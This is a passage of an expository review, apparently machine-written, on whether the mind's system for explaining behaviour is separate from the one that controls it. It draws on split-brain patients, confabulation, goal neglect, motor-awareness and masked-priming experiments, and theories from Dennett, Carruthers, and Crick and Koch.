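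A larger problem is that the operation creates the ignorance that the test reveals. In terms of the delivery robot, the surgeon has cut the wire between the planner's charge register and the reporter, so the reporter has fallen back on watching the wheels. This proves that the reporter can work that way, but not that it did so before the cut. Gazzaniga cites a 1962 experiment by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer as evidence of the interpreter in intact brains. They gave people adrenaline without telling them its effects, and these people reported elation after meeting a cheerful confederate and anger after meeting an angry one. But Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo tried to reproduce the cheerful half of the experiment in 1979 and failed.

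Researchers also dispute how complete the separation is. In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. Like earlier patients, they could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could report whether something had appeared anywhere in their field of vision, and where, equally well aloud or with either hand. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent in control.

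Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that two separate systems could produce the same behaviour. Either hemisphere may be able to steer either arm in simple pointing. Connections deep in the brain, which the surgeon leaves intact, may carry rough information about location. Patients may also learn to cue themselves, for example with tiny eye or face movements that reveal to one hemisphere what the other has seen. One patient, L.B., could name digits flashed to his right hemisphere, but took longer with larger digits. He admitted that he counted up silently until a number "stood out".

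Supporters of both views later wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agree that perception in split-brain patients is largely divided, that the control of action can remain unified under some conditions, and that the evidence cannot settle whether such a patient is one conscious agent or two. They suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not identify or name what was there.

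The shovel result still holds up fairly well. To explain his choice, P.S. needed to know that the picture showed snow, and knowing only that something had appeared on the left would not have told him that. According to Volz and colleagues, information about location crossed between the hemispheres in Pinto's patients too, but information about identity did not. The dispute does weaken the idea that the speaking half merely watches while the other half acts.

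A group based partly in Santa Barbara has since tested new patients. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three people whose callosum was completely cut with a man called BT. BT's surgeon had meant to cut everything but stopped because an artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). The remaining fibres mainly connect visual areas, so the researchers expected BT to pass the visual tests and fail the others.

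In another test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on either that hand or the other one.

| Patient | Callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

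BT showed no disconnection on this or any other test. His brain activity also looked normal. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, reports the same for patients with spared fibres generally. The researchers think his brain rerouted communication between the hemispheres through the remaining fibres in the six years since the operation, but nobody tested him early on, so he may never have had any symptoms. These test results also come from only one man, and many of the tests had only a few trials.

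If a centimetre of callosum can carry that much, healthy people probably have enough fibres between the relevant parts of their brains to carry the information they need to explain their choices. When they misexplain a choice, that information is probably either not sent or not in a form that the explaining system can use. This is an inference from tests of touch, sight and language, since the researchers did not ask BT to explain his choices.

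One of the other patients, TJ, did offer an explanation. She could not arrange four coloured blocks into a square with her right hand, and after some effort she said there was something wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly copied most of the patterns. Bekir and colleagues present this as an anecdote. The left hemisphere controls the right hand and also produces speech, so here, unlike in the shovel case, the explanation and the failed action came from the same side of the brain, and the explanation was still wrong.

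### False answers that nobody stops

Neurologists had described confabulation long before the split-brain studies. It often follows damage to the lower and inner parts of the frontal lobes, for instance when an aneurysm bursts on the artery that supplies them. It also occurs in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually results from heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks may say with complete confidence that he took a business trip yesterday.

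Some patients also act on what they say. The neurologist Armin Schnider has described a 58-year-old woman who insisted that she had to go home and feed her baby, although her child was over 30. Schnider thinks such patients have lost a mechanism that filters out memories irrelevant to the present. In his experiments, they looked through a series of pictures and picked out any that had come up before. When he showed them the same pictures again and asked them to count only repetitions within the second series, they increasingly picked out pictures they remembered from the first.

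This woman was wrong that she had a hungry baby, but her explanation of her behaviour may well have been accurate. Her belief both led her towards the door and supplied her answer. Like that of the robot with the falsely low charge estimate, her case is better evidence for a shared representation than against one. P.S. is the opposite case, because the chicken shed had played no part in what his left hand did.

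After a stroke in the right hemisphere, some people cannot move their left arm but insist that they can. Joseph Babinski named this denial of paralysis anosognosia in 1914. If a doctor asks them to raise the arm, they may say that they have done so, or that they are tired, or that their arthritis is bad today. Vilayanur Ramachandran offered several such patients a choice between a task for one hand and a better-rewarded task that needed two, such as tying a shoelace. They generally chose the two-handed task and tried to do it. Their false belief therefore affected what they tried to do as well as what they said.

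*The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* extends Gazzaniga's theory by proposing that damage to the right hemisphere cuts off the interpreter in the left, which then receives no information about the problem. In 2005, Anna Berti and colleagues compared the brain damage of paralysed patients who denied their paralysis with that of paralysed patients who did not. The deniers more often had damage in areas that help to plan movements. Berti and colleagues concluded instead that the brain monitors movement within the same network that controls it, which is closer to the *same mechanism* sense than anything in the split-brain literature. However, their evidence concerns awareness of whether one is moving, and a person can know that without knowing why they are moving.

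In *Brain Fiction* (2005), the philosopher William Hirstein offers a general account of these disorders in which confabulation requires two failures. First, a damaged memory or perceptual process produces a false answer. Second, executive processes in the frontal lobes, which would normally check the answer and hold it back, fail to do so. A healthy person who is asked about yesterday may also think of an old business trip, but she notices that it cannot have happened yesterday and says something else.

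The best argument for a two-stage account is that memory loss alone usually doesn't cause confabulation. People with severe amnesia from hippocampal damage but intact frontal lobes mostly say that they can't remember. The account also explains why patients with quite different faults in memory or perception are similarly confident and similarly fail to correct themselves.

If Hirstein is right, a healthy person's explanations normally pass through part of the controlling system before she says them. Holding back a false answer is an act of control, much like holding back a habit. Explanation and control would then share some mechanisms, though the processes that generate an answer could still be separate from the ones that produced the behaviour.

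Split-brain surgery leaves the frontal lobes in place, but P.S. still confabulated. So did healthy shoppers and people who explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected. In all these cases, the false answer was plausible and the person had nothing to hand that contradicted it. An executive check of the kind Hirstein describes could compare an answer with other things the person knows. This would catch a claim about an impossible business trip but let through P.S.'s explanation about the chicken shed. The check would therefore make explanations more sensible without necessarily raising their fidelity.

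### Knowing the rule and breaking it

People can also say what they should do but fail to do it. John Duncan named one form of this *goal neglect*, and in 1996 he and his colleagues described a simple way to produce it. Letters and digits flashed in pairs, side by side, and participants had to read aloud the letters on one side. Near the end of each trial, a plus or a minus sign appeared. A plus meant "watch the right side from now on", and a minus meant the left. Some participants carried on as if there had been no sign, often for several trials in a row, though they could say what the signs meant when the experimenters asked.

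Neglect was common among patients with frontal damage, but it also occurred in healthy people, mostly those who scored low on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material. In later experiments, published in 2008, Duncan and colleagues found that people neglected a rule more often when the instructions had contained more rules in total, even if the extra rules did not apply to the current trial. They think that rules compete for a place in a limited mental model of the task, and that a rule can lose its place while staying in memory.

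This explanation also suggests why participants can still state the rule. The experimenter's question mentions the signs, which reminds them of the rule, whereas during the trial they have to remember it unprompted. The question may therefore account for part of the difference between stating the rule and following it.

Young children can also answer correctly about a rule while failing to follow it. In 1996, Philip Zelazo, Douglas Frye and Tanya Rapus published a study of three-year-olds sorting cards that differed in colour and shape. Suppose the cards show red trucks and blue flowers, and there are two trays, one marked with a blue truck and the other with a red flower. In the colour game, a red truck goes with the red flower. After a few cards, the experimenter tells the child they will now play the shape game, in which trucks go with the truck. Most three-year-olds keep sorting by colour.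 If the experimenter asks, "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?", they point to the correct tray, but then put the next truck in the wrong one. Some did this after sorting only one card by the old rule. Most five-year-olds switch without difficulty.

Zelazo and his colleagues think that a three-year-old knows both pairs of rules but cannot yet reflect on them and choose between them. In this view, children can state a rule before they can use it to control their behaviour when another rule competes with it.

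Yuko Munakata and Benjamin Yerys objected in 2001 that the question was easier than sorting the cards. "Where do the trucks go?" does not mention colour, so nothing in it conflicts with the answer. But the child has to sort a red truck, and its colour prompts them to choose the wrong tray. When Munakata and Yerys asked "Where do the red trucks go in the shape game?" instead, children did much worse, and the gap between their answers and their sorting largely disappeared.

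Munakata's explanation is that a representation can be weak or strong. A three-year-old's weak grasp of the new rule is enough to answer an easy question but not to overcome a habit, whether the child is answering or sorting. One representation could then serve both speech and action. A critic could object that the harder question is the sorting task put into words, so matching results are no surprise. Even so, the original gap is no longer good evidence that children have separate stores of rules for talking and acting.

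### What a double dissociation proves

Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when one patient fails at task A but manages task B, while another manages A but fails at B. They use it mainly to rule out the possibility that one task is just harder than the other. If some people can explain their behaviour but not control it, control might simply be harder. But difficulty alone can't account for the results if other people can control their behaviour but not explain it.

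A double dissociation does not prove that two separate systems exist. David Plaut showed this in 1995 with a computer model of reading, a single network trained to map written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections made it worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, and severe damage to another set had the opposite effect, although neither set was dedicated to either kind of word. Two tasks can also dissociate because they share one process but each also uses others of its own. So a double dissociation between explanation and control would count against the *same mechanism* sense in its strictest form, where explanation and control share every part. It would leave open a *shared representation*, *mutual influence* and accurate *agreement*.

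The evidence from patients and children does not quite amount to a double dissociation. P.S. acted sensibly but explained his action wrongly. A double dissociation would also require someone who explains her own actions correctly but fails to control them. Duncan's participants and Zelazo's three-year-olds stated a rule and broke it, but stating a rule is not the same as explaining one's own behaviour. A child who says that trucks go with the truck has not explained why she just put one with the flower.

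One of the first split-brain patients seems to be an example of someone who lost some control of her behaviour but could still offer explanations for it. Marinsek and Gazzaniga quote her account of trying to open a door with her right hand while her left hand pushed it shut, and of putting on a dress with one hand while the other pulled it off. She described the failure of control accurately but blamed it on the muscles on her left side.

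## How much control runs without anything a person can report?

The patient whose hands worked against each other at the door could see what her left hand was doing. Experimenters hide the hand from view to find out how much healthy people know about their own movements.

In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects* (1998), Fourneret and Jeannerod asked 13 people to trace lines straight ahead on a graphic tablet. A mirror hid each person's hand and showed a line from a computer screen in its place. On some trials, the computer made this line veer 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to the left or right. People steered the other way, so the line they saw came out straight while their hand moved at an angle. When asked which way their hand had gone, they grossly underestimated the angle, and nine of the 13 also misjudged the direction.

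Angles are hard to put into words, so in a second session participants closed their eyes and drew the direction they thought their hand had moved. These answers were poor too, so the problem was not just finding words. The information that corrected the hand was no more available for deliberate drawing than for speech.

People can also start responding to a change before they are aware of it. In a 1991 experiment by Umberto Castiello and colleagues, a target sometimes jumped while people were reaching for it. The hand started to change course about 300 milliseconds before people became aware of the jump.

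People do notice large distortions. *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* describes a tracking task in which the computer rotated the visual feedback. People could not tell a 20-degree rotation from none, although they made larger errors and changed direction more. They noticed a 60-degree rotation, and only that one left an after-effect when it stopped halfway through the movement. People may correct differently when they notice a distortion, but a rotation three times as large might leave a stronger after-effect whether or not people noticed it. People may also know more about their movements than they report, since later experiments found that their confidence in a movement can reflect deviations they did not notice.

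### What typists report and what their fingers register

In 2010, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump published a similar experiment on skilled typists. As people typed single words, the computer secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. Typists normally slow down after hitting a wrong key, so Logan and Crump could compare two signs of error detection, what the typists said and how fast they typed next.

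| Keystrokes | Word on the screen | What typists usually reported | Typing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | No error | Normal speed |
| Wrong | Wrong | Error | Slower |
| Wrong | Correct (computer fixed it) | No error | Slower |
| Correct | Wrong (computer inserted an error) | Error | Normal speed |

The typists reported errors based on what the screen showed, but they slowed down when their fingers had actually made an error. Logan and Crump explain this with two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop reads or composes the text, passes one word at a time to the inner loop, and checks the screen for errors. The inner loop turns each word into letters and the letters into keystrokes, and checks them by the feel of the fingers on the keys. The outer loop has little information about how the inner loop works. Typists slowed down badly when Logan and Crump told them to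 type only the letters that belong to one hand, which forced them to attend to their hands.

Typists even have trouble saying where the keys are. *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010) asked skilled typists to judge the direction from one letter to another on the keyboard. Those who had to imagine the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who could look at it or who typed the two letters first. Typists seemed to rely on their finger movements to work out where the keys were.

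The outer loop chooses the word, checks the result and supplies the report, so it comes close to the *same mechanism* sense at the level of words. The inner loop controls the keystrokes but contributes little to the report, and the experimenters could change the report without changing the slowing. Explanation and control might therefore share a mechanism at one level of an action but not at the level below. However, typing is a habit, so these results don't show whether executive control also runs without report.

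### Cues that nobody sees

Earlier models of the mind assumed that executive control needs conscious information, as De Pisapia (2013) notes in *Unconscious information processing in executive control*. Researchers mostly test this with *masked priming*, in which they flash a shape, the prime, and follow it so quickly with a second shape that people cannot tell what the first was.

*Unconscious activation of the cognitive control system in the human prefrontal cortex* (Lau and Passingham, 2007) applied the method to task preparation. A diamond or a square told people whether to judge the sound or the meaning of the next word. A smaller diamond or square appeared just before this cue and sometimes signalled the other task. These misleading primes made people slower and less accurate, even though they could identify the primes only at chance level. On those trials, brain scans showed less activity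 in areas that serve the instructed task and more in areas that serve the other one. The primes had apparently led people to start preparing for the wrong task, rather than just distracting them.

If a few visible primes had caused the interference, it should have been stronger when the primes were easier to see. Leonard and Chiu explain in *What You Set Is Not What You See* that, with this kind of mask, people saw the prime less well when it came 83 milliseconds before the cue than when it came 16 milliseconds before. The interference appeared only in the 83-millisecond condition. This is good evidence against the idea that visible primes caused it, though the longer gap also gave the prime more time to act. The experiment was small, with 12 participants, and the researchers excluded two because they identified the primes better in the condition meant to hide them.

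Executive control also includes stopping an action. In *Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network*, Van Gaal, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2010) told people to press a button for one signal and hold back for another, the no-go signal. An unseen no-go signal activated frontal areas involved in stopping, and people with more activation slowed down more. In *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition*, the meaning of each shape changed from trial to trial, so people could not rely on a fixed habit. Showing an unseen no-go signal before a visible one still raised the rate at which people held back by 10.8%.

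An unseen no-go signal slightly delays an action that a visible one usually prevents. In *The Divergent Effects of Fear and Disgust on Inhibitory Control*, people took an average of 475 milliseconds to respond after an unseen no-go signal and 466 after an unseen go signal. In *Social exclusion modulates priorities of attention allocation in cognitive control*, people held back on 84% of trials when they could see the no-go signal, but pressed the button on more than 99% of trials when a mask hid it.

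The evidence is weaker that people adjust their control after a conflict they didn't consciously see. Suppose someone has to report which way an arrow points, and a small arrow shown just beforehand points the other way. The conflict slows her down, but on the next trial a misleading arrow affects her less. According to *Conscious and unconscious context-specific cognitive control*, several studies found this adjustment only when people had seen the misleading arrow. A near-copy of one of those experiments, with shorter pauses and no warning sound, found it with unseen arrows too. *Comparing Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Adaptation* also found it, in both speed and errors. The review *Consciousness and cognitive control* treats these conflicts separately from explicit cues such as the diamond, for which results have been more consistent.

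### Were the cues really invisible?

Researchers usually check whether primes are unconscious by asking people to identify them in a separate test, and call them unconscious if the average score is not reliably above chance. But a small test can fail to detect that people see the primes slightly. The 18 people in the fear and disgust study got 51.6% right where chance was 50%, and given how much their scores varied, the true average could have been as high as about 56%. Sometimes the mask clearly fails, as in *Is conflict adaptation triggered by feature repetitions?*, where people identified 34% of "masked" primes when guessing would give 25%.

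A second problem lies in comparing the two measures. A difference of nine milliseconds can be statistically reliable because it is averaged over many trials, even if each response carries almost no information about the prime. Someone with equally little information would score close to chance on the identification test. When researchers put both measures on the same scale for unseen numbers, the effect on responses was no more sensitive to the numbers than people's guesses were. Many older results may therefore show that people had very faint information about the prime, which affected their reports and actions about equally.

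Lau and Passingham's result is less exposed to this objection, because their effect was larger when the primes were harder to see. Even if the result stands, the cue acted on people who were watching for diamonds and squares throughout, as Leonard and Chiu point out, and who had learned what each shape meant from instructions they could repeat. In Norman and Shallice's terms, the unseen shape raised the activation of a schema that the supervisor had already prepared. So people can be unable to report an influence on executive control but still able to report the rule that gives it its effect.

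### Where the feeling of acting comes from

People usually feel that they are making their own movements, even if they know little about how. The leading explanation of this feeling, the *comparator model*, comes from engineering theories of control. For a person raising an arm, it goes like this:

1. The brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of the command to a *forward model*, an internal simulation of the body.
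2. The forward model predicts the feedback that the movement should produce, such as the feel of a rising arm.
3. The actual feedback arrives a little later from the eyes, skin and muscles.
4. The comparator checks the feedback against the prediction. A match gives the feeling of being in control, and a mismatch prompts a correction or, if it is large, a feeling that something else moved the arm.

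The prediction is useful because real feedback is slow. Someone adjusting a shower with a long pipe may turn the tap, feel no change, turn it further and scald herself. A controller that waits for delayed feedback can overshoot and overcorrect in the same way, but one with a forward model can start correcting before the feedback arrives.

Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert, who developed the model, think that people are mostly aware of the predicted movement, and of the actual one only when the prediction fails. This fits the mirror experiment in that participants tended to report roughly the straight movement they had intended. But their predictions were wrong by up to 10 degrees, and most participants still misreported the movement. The model therefore needs the further assumption that people can correct small mismatches without noticing them, and it does not by itself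 predict how small those mismatches must be.

Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie proposed in 2007 that the feeling of acting comes from comparators of this kind, while judgements about acting also draw on a narrative, a person's running story of who she is and what she is doing. The woman who closed the window would feel herself crossing the room because her movements matched the predictions. She would judge that she was dealing with the traffic partly because that made sense in the meeting. The feeling would involve a *shared representation*, since the same comparison corrects the movement and produces the feeling, but the judgement might have no such connection with what caused her to act.

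In *Control Consciousness*, Mandik (2010) makes the related proposal that motor commands, or copies of them, contribute directly to control consciousness, the experience of seeming to be in control of one's actions. People can be aware of moving an anaesthetised limb that sends back no sensation, so feedback from the body cannot be the only source of this experience. Jesse Prinz had suggested that the forward model supplies an image of the expected sensation instead. Mandik replies that people can usually tell an imagined apple from a seen one, mainly because they can turn or stretch the imagined one at will. He thinks they could not tell the two apart if they were conscious only of the resulting images and never of the control itself.

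In Mandik's theory, conscious control occurs at the middle levels of the motor hierarchy. The abstract goal at the top ("grab a coffee mug") and the detailed muscle commands at the bottom are both unconscious. By the estimates he cites, the eye transmits about a million bits per second and the motor system puts out only 10 to 12, so the experience of control should be thin. He uses this to explain why some philosophers find no such experience when they look for it. If he is right, part of the controlling system is itself conscious, but it makes people aware only that they are acting and roughly how. The woman could not learn from it whether the noise or the cold had made her go to the window.

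### The timing of decisions and the feeling of will

Mandik's theory implies that an unconscious state comes before the conscious experience of control, as Benjamin Libet's experiments of the 1980s seemed to show. Libet's participants flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it and used a fast clock to note when they decided to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of brain activity, the *readiness potential*, which began 300 to 500 milliseconds before the reported decision. Many readers concluded that the brain decides first and the conscious decision is a by-product.

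Mandik denies that this makes conscious will an illusion. People consciously hear sounds even though each sound reaches the ear before they are aware of it. He thinks someone can likewise consciously will an action even though the willing began before they experienced it.

In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene questioned whether the build-up reflects a decision at all. They modelled the activity before a movement as

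dx = (I − kx) dt + noise.

Here x is the current level of activity, I is a weak constant push from the instruction to move at some point, and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. x settles near I/k, a little below the threshold for moving, and fluctuates at random. When a chance rise carries it over the threshold, the wrist moves. Researchers see the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. Every recording they use ends in a crossing, so the average climbs towards the threshold. Rises that fall back produce no movement, so they never enter the average.

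In this model, the early part of the climb is mostly noise, and the decision comes at the crossing, much closer to the time people report. Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting the wait with an unpredictable click and telling people to respond at once. The fastest responses tended to follow a slow drift like a readiness potential, though nobody could have been preparing for the click. This removes the best reason for thinking the brain had decided half a second early, but it does not show that the conscious decision caused the flick.

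Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tried to produce the feeling of will in people who had not caused the event. In their 1999 study, a participant and a confederate used a computer mouse together to move a cursor over pictures of small objects, stopping from time to time. On some trials, the confederate secretly steered the cursor to a particular picture, such as a swan, and the participant heard the object's name through headphones. Participants gave higher ratings for having intended the stop when they heard the word one or five seconds before it than when they heard the word 30 seconds before or just after. Wegner concluded that people infer that they willed an action when a fitting thought comes just before it and they see no other cause.

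The main reply is that two people moving one mouse is an unusually ambiguous case. The participant's own hand was moving too, so a comparator would have had little information to use, and the average ratings were middling, which looks more like uncertainty than a firm illusion. The study shows that inference can affect the feeling of will, but it leaves open whether the feeling has other sources when someone acts alone.

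### Planning or only execution?

In most of these experiments, people could report the plan. The people at the mirror knew they wanted a straight line, and the typists knew the word. Before the recording started, Libet's participants had agreed to flick a wrist. Depending on the experiment, people did not notice how the body carried out the plan, what small event had triggered or slowed it, or exactly when it began.

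In 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller reported that an unseen instruction could lead people to add two digits. That would mean people can choose a task and carry out its steps without awareness. Two larger preregistered experiments, with better checks on what people had seen, did not reproduce the effect.

*Consciousness and Action Control* (Morsella and Poehlman, 2014) describes wide agreement that consciousness brings together information that would otherwise stay separate. It cites neurological disorders in which actions disconnected from consciousness often seem impulsive or inappropriate, as though relevant information had not influenced them. But a disorder may impair both the action and the awareness of it, so these cases cannot show that awareness normally keeps actions sensible. Experiments in which healthy people form a conscious plan and then act on it test this better.

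In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared consequential choices with arbitrary ones. On some trials, people chose which of two charities would receive $1,000. On others, they made the same key press, but both charities received $500 whatever they chose. A readiness potential, the signal Libet measured, appeared before the arbitrary choices and was largely absent before the consequential ones. Some other unconscious process may have settled the consequential choices, but the readiness potential is not evidence that one did.

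## Which theories separate the explaining system from the controlling one?

People correct their movements, respond to unseen signals and type whole pages without being able to say how. A theory of the mind therefore has to account for why people can report only some of what guides their behaviour. In one family of theories, the part of the mind that explains behaviour is separate from the part that controls it, and receives only some of the information used for control.

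### A press secretary in the flow chart

Dennett designed his 1978 flow chart to show how a system built from unconscious parts could come to talk about an inner life. He starts with three kinds of access to information. *Computational access* means that one part of a system can use what another part has produced. The chess programs of the time often gave their executive routine only a single number for each position, and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky complained that this was too little access for good reasoning. *Public access* means that outsiders can find out what the system is doing. To get this access, a programmer has to write a print-out routine and connect it to whatever she wants to see. *Personal access* is a person's access to the contents of her own consciousness, and Dennett hopes to build it out of the other two.

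A print-out routine can easily miss information that the rest of the program uses. Dennett compares such a routine to Ron Nessen, President Ford's press secretary while Henry Kissinger was Secretary of State. Much of what Kissinger knew never reached the public because Nessen didn't know it. The information a system uses for control may overlap a lot with the information it reports, but Dennett thinks the overlap depends on how someone happened to connect the parts.

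Dennett calls the speech component of his chart PR. It takes its orders from an executive component, Control, and the information it can express comes from M, a short-term buffer memory. When the woman's colleague asks why she closed the window, the parts work together like this:

1. Control starts an introspection routine and sends a question to M.
2. M returns an answer, or nothing.
3. Control assesses the answer. It may censor it, interpret it in the light of other information, draw inferences from it, or leave it as it is.
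4. Control orders PR to say something.
5. PR turns the order into a sentence, and the sentence into movements of her mouth.

Perception, problem solving and dreaming all send material to M. Control also leaves a partial record there of its own goals, plans, intentions and beliefs. Suppose the cold made the woman get up. She is lying if M holds a record of this but Control censors it out of politeness and has PR mention the traffic instead. She is confabulating if M holds no such record and Control infers a reason from the noise and from what she just did.

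Information can also get garbled on its way from M to PR, so Dennett gives up his earlier view that people cannot be wrong about what they are aware₁ of. He now uses the same facts to explain why people feel infallible. They check their words against what they meant to say, and when the two match, nothing seems to have gone wrong.

Dennett's evidence that control and publication can be separated is a 1973 experiment by James Lackner and Merrill Garrett. Participants heard different speech in each ear and attended to only one. The attended ear received ambiguous sentences, such as "He put out the lantern to signal the attack", which could mean that he extinguished the lantern or that he set it outside. In the other ear, some people heard "He extinguished the lantern" and others heard something neutral or irrelevant. Nobody could report what the unattended voice had said, but people who had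 heard the clarifying sentence favoured its meaning more often. Dennett concludes that they had processed the meaning of the unattended sentence and used it, although it never reached M.

Daniel Holender objected in 1986 that listeners in such experiments may briefly switch their attention to the other ear. The hint also affected only how people understood a sentence, which is quite different from controlling what they do. The experiment supports Dennett's claim that information can have effects without becoming reportable, but it provides little evidence about whether the executive itself works that way.

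The chart also separates explanation from control less than the comparison with Nessen suggests. Control starts the introspection, issues the question, edits the answer and orders the speech. In the terms of that comparison, Kissinger fetches the file, rewrites it and hands Nessen a statement to read out. Only PR is fully separate, and without it the woman could not speak but would still control the rest of her behaviour. Because Control does most of the explaining as well as most of the controlling, the chart rules out the *same mechanism* sense only in its strictest form.

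The case for *shared representation* is weaker, because M holds a partial copy of Control's intentions. Altering the copy would change what the woman said about closing the window, but not whether she had closed it. The chart does allow *mutual influence*. When PR can't find words for an experience, the failure feeds back to Control, which may direct perception differently and so change the experience. Dennett thinks this may be how learning the vocabulary of wine tasting helps people taste more differences between wines.

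Dennett worries about how much he has assigned to Control. It has to search long-term memory, send M the right queries and organise plans, and in 1978 nobody knew how to build such a thing. He admits the danger of explaining the simple jobs at the edge of the system by putting an almost all-knowing executive at its centre. This is a serious gap in his account of how explanation relates to control, since most of that relation lies inside Control, the one box he leaves unexplained.

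### Reading one's own mind

In Dennett's chart, Control can put a record of its own intentions where the speech component can reach it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers denies that people have even this much access to their decisions. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that they learn about their own beliefs, desires, intentions and decisions the way they learn about other people's, by inferring them from behaviour and circumstances. Psychologists call this ability mind-reading.

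The woman at the window has more evidence about herself than her colleague does. Carruthers thinks her mind-reading system receives whatever her brain makes widely available to its specialised systems, including perceptions, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech, but not her decisions. If the words "that traffic!" run through her head as she stands up, they might express a decision to close the window, a complaint, or a worry about the drive home. Her mind-reading system has to infer which, much as it would if her colleague had said them aloud, and it does so too quickly for her to notice. Carruthers adds that the system works on the assumption that people have direct access to their own minds, a useful simplification that makes its conclusions seem like direct knowledge.

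On this theory, the explaining system is like the reporter that watches the robot's wheels, except that it also receives some of the robot's internal signals. Carruthers therefore denies the *same mechanism* sense, and he denies *shared representation* for decisions and other attitudes. But he accepts that people know what they are seeing, imagining and saying to themselves without interpreting their behaviour. So a shared representation remains possible wherever control uses images or words, as in mental arithmetic.

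Carruthers uses confabulation as his main evidence. If people interpret themselves, they should make mistakes when the evidence is misleading, and they should be unable to tell when this has happened. P.S.'s explanation of the shovel fits this prediction, as do the explanations people gave for choosing a face they had rejected. Carruthers also cites experiments that Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty published in 2003, in which people nodded or shook their heads while listening to a message, supposedly to test a pair of headphones. Nodding made them more confident in their thoughts. It increased agreement with strong arguments but also disagreement with weak ones, apparently because listeners took their nodding as a sign that their objections were right.

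Many philosophers reply that confabulation shows only that people sometimes interpret themselves. On this view, people might also have direct access to their attitudes and turn to interpretation when that access fails. Carruthers answers that defenders of this view need to explain when people use each method, and that a single method explains the data more simply. His point about simplicity is fair, but his own theory is hard to prove wrong because he attributes correct reports to good evidence and wrong ones to bad evidence.

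In the study of homes and films by Morris and colleagues, the choosers were more accurate than the paid observers, which fits both direct access and Carruthers's theory. Carruthers would expect this result because the observers could not hear the choosers' inner speech or see what they pictured. An experimenter could try to separate the two explanations by having people repeat a nonsense word while they choose, which makes inner speech difficult. If their accuracy then fell to the observers' level, Carruthers would have a strong case.

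His theory makes a riskier prediction about disorders. If people use the same system to read their own minds and other people's, damage to it should impair both abilities. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who think people have a separate mechanism for monitoring their own minds, argued in *Mindreading* (2003) that autism and schizophrenia are counterexamples.

Many people with autism find it hard to work out what others are thinking. Nichols and Stich pointed to a 1994 study in which three adults with Asperger's syndrome carried a beeper and, whenever it sounded, described what was in their minds. They could do this, mostly describing visual images. Carruthers replies that his theory allows people to report mental images without much interpretation, and that the three had some ability to understand other minds anyway.

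Reports of intentions are a better test. Wendy Phillips and colleagues had children aim a toy gun at one of several targets while the experimenters secretly controlled which one fell. When the wrong target fell, children with autism were more likely than other children to say they had been aiming at it, as Carruthers would predict. But James Russell and Elisabeth Hill found no such difference in a similar test in 2001. The evidence from autism is therefore inconclusive, partly because difficulties with mind-reading in autism vary widely in severity.

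Schizophrenia is supposed to show the reverse. Some patients feel that an outside force is moving their limbs or putting thoughts into their heads. Nichols and Stich cite evidence that these patients do well on tests of reading other minds. Carruthers attributes the symptoms to a fault in the comparator. If a movement occurs without a matching prediction, a patient with an intact mind-reading system could reasonably conclude that someone else caused it. This reply is fairly convincing, because patients who complain of an inserted thought can usually say what the thought is, but are mistaken about where it came from.

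The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has used the same beeper method to raise a different problem for Carruthers. Many ordinary people report having a definite thought at the moment of the beep without any words or images. One woman was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck, but she found no sentence or picture of either vehicle in her mind. If she was right, she knew her thought without any of the evidence that Carruthers says she needs. Carruthers suggests that such people interpret themselves in the instant after the beep, using their situation and what they were doing just before. That might work for someone staring at a shelf in a shop, but it works less well for this woman, because little in her surroundings would reveal that she was comparing two vehicles.

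Carruthers's theory allows *agreement* between the two systems, since a good interpreter with plenty of evidence will often be right. It also allows *mutual influence*. Someone who interprets her inner speech as a decision may then act on it, partly because she wants to be someone who carries out her decisions.

### Controllers that nobody experiences

In *The Unconscious Homunculus* (2000), the molecular biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch accepted the idea of an executive in the head but thought that people do not experience it. They called it a homunculus, or "little man", and drew on the linguist Ray Jackendoff's theory of consciousness, which implies that people are not directly conscious of their thoughts. On their account, the homunculus takes in information from the senses, thinks, plans and carries out voluntary actions. A person is conscious only of images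 and of spoken or silent speech that represent some of this activity.

Crick and Koch (2003) offered a rough picture in which the front of the brain "looks at" the sensory systems, which are mostly at the back. They said this did not lead to an endless series of little men, and they acknowledged that there was no consensus on whether activity in the front of the brain is largely unconscious.

The same article also contrasts fast, stereotyped "zombie modes" with a slower conscious system that takes time to choose thoughts and responses. This can be reconciled with the claim that the homunculus is unconscious if the homunculus uses conscious images as material while its own operations remain unconscious, as a person might plan a route with a map without knowing how she reads it. An image could then both guide an action and supply a report of it, which would make it a *shared representation*.

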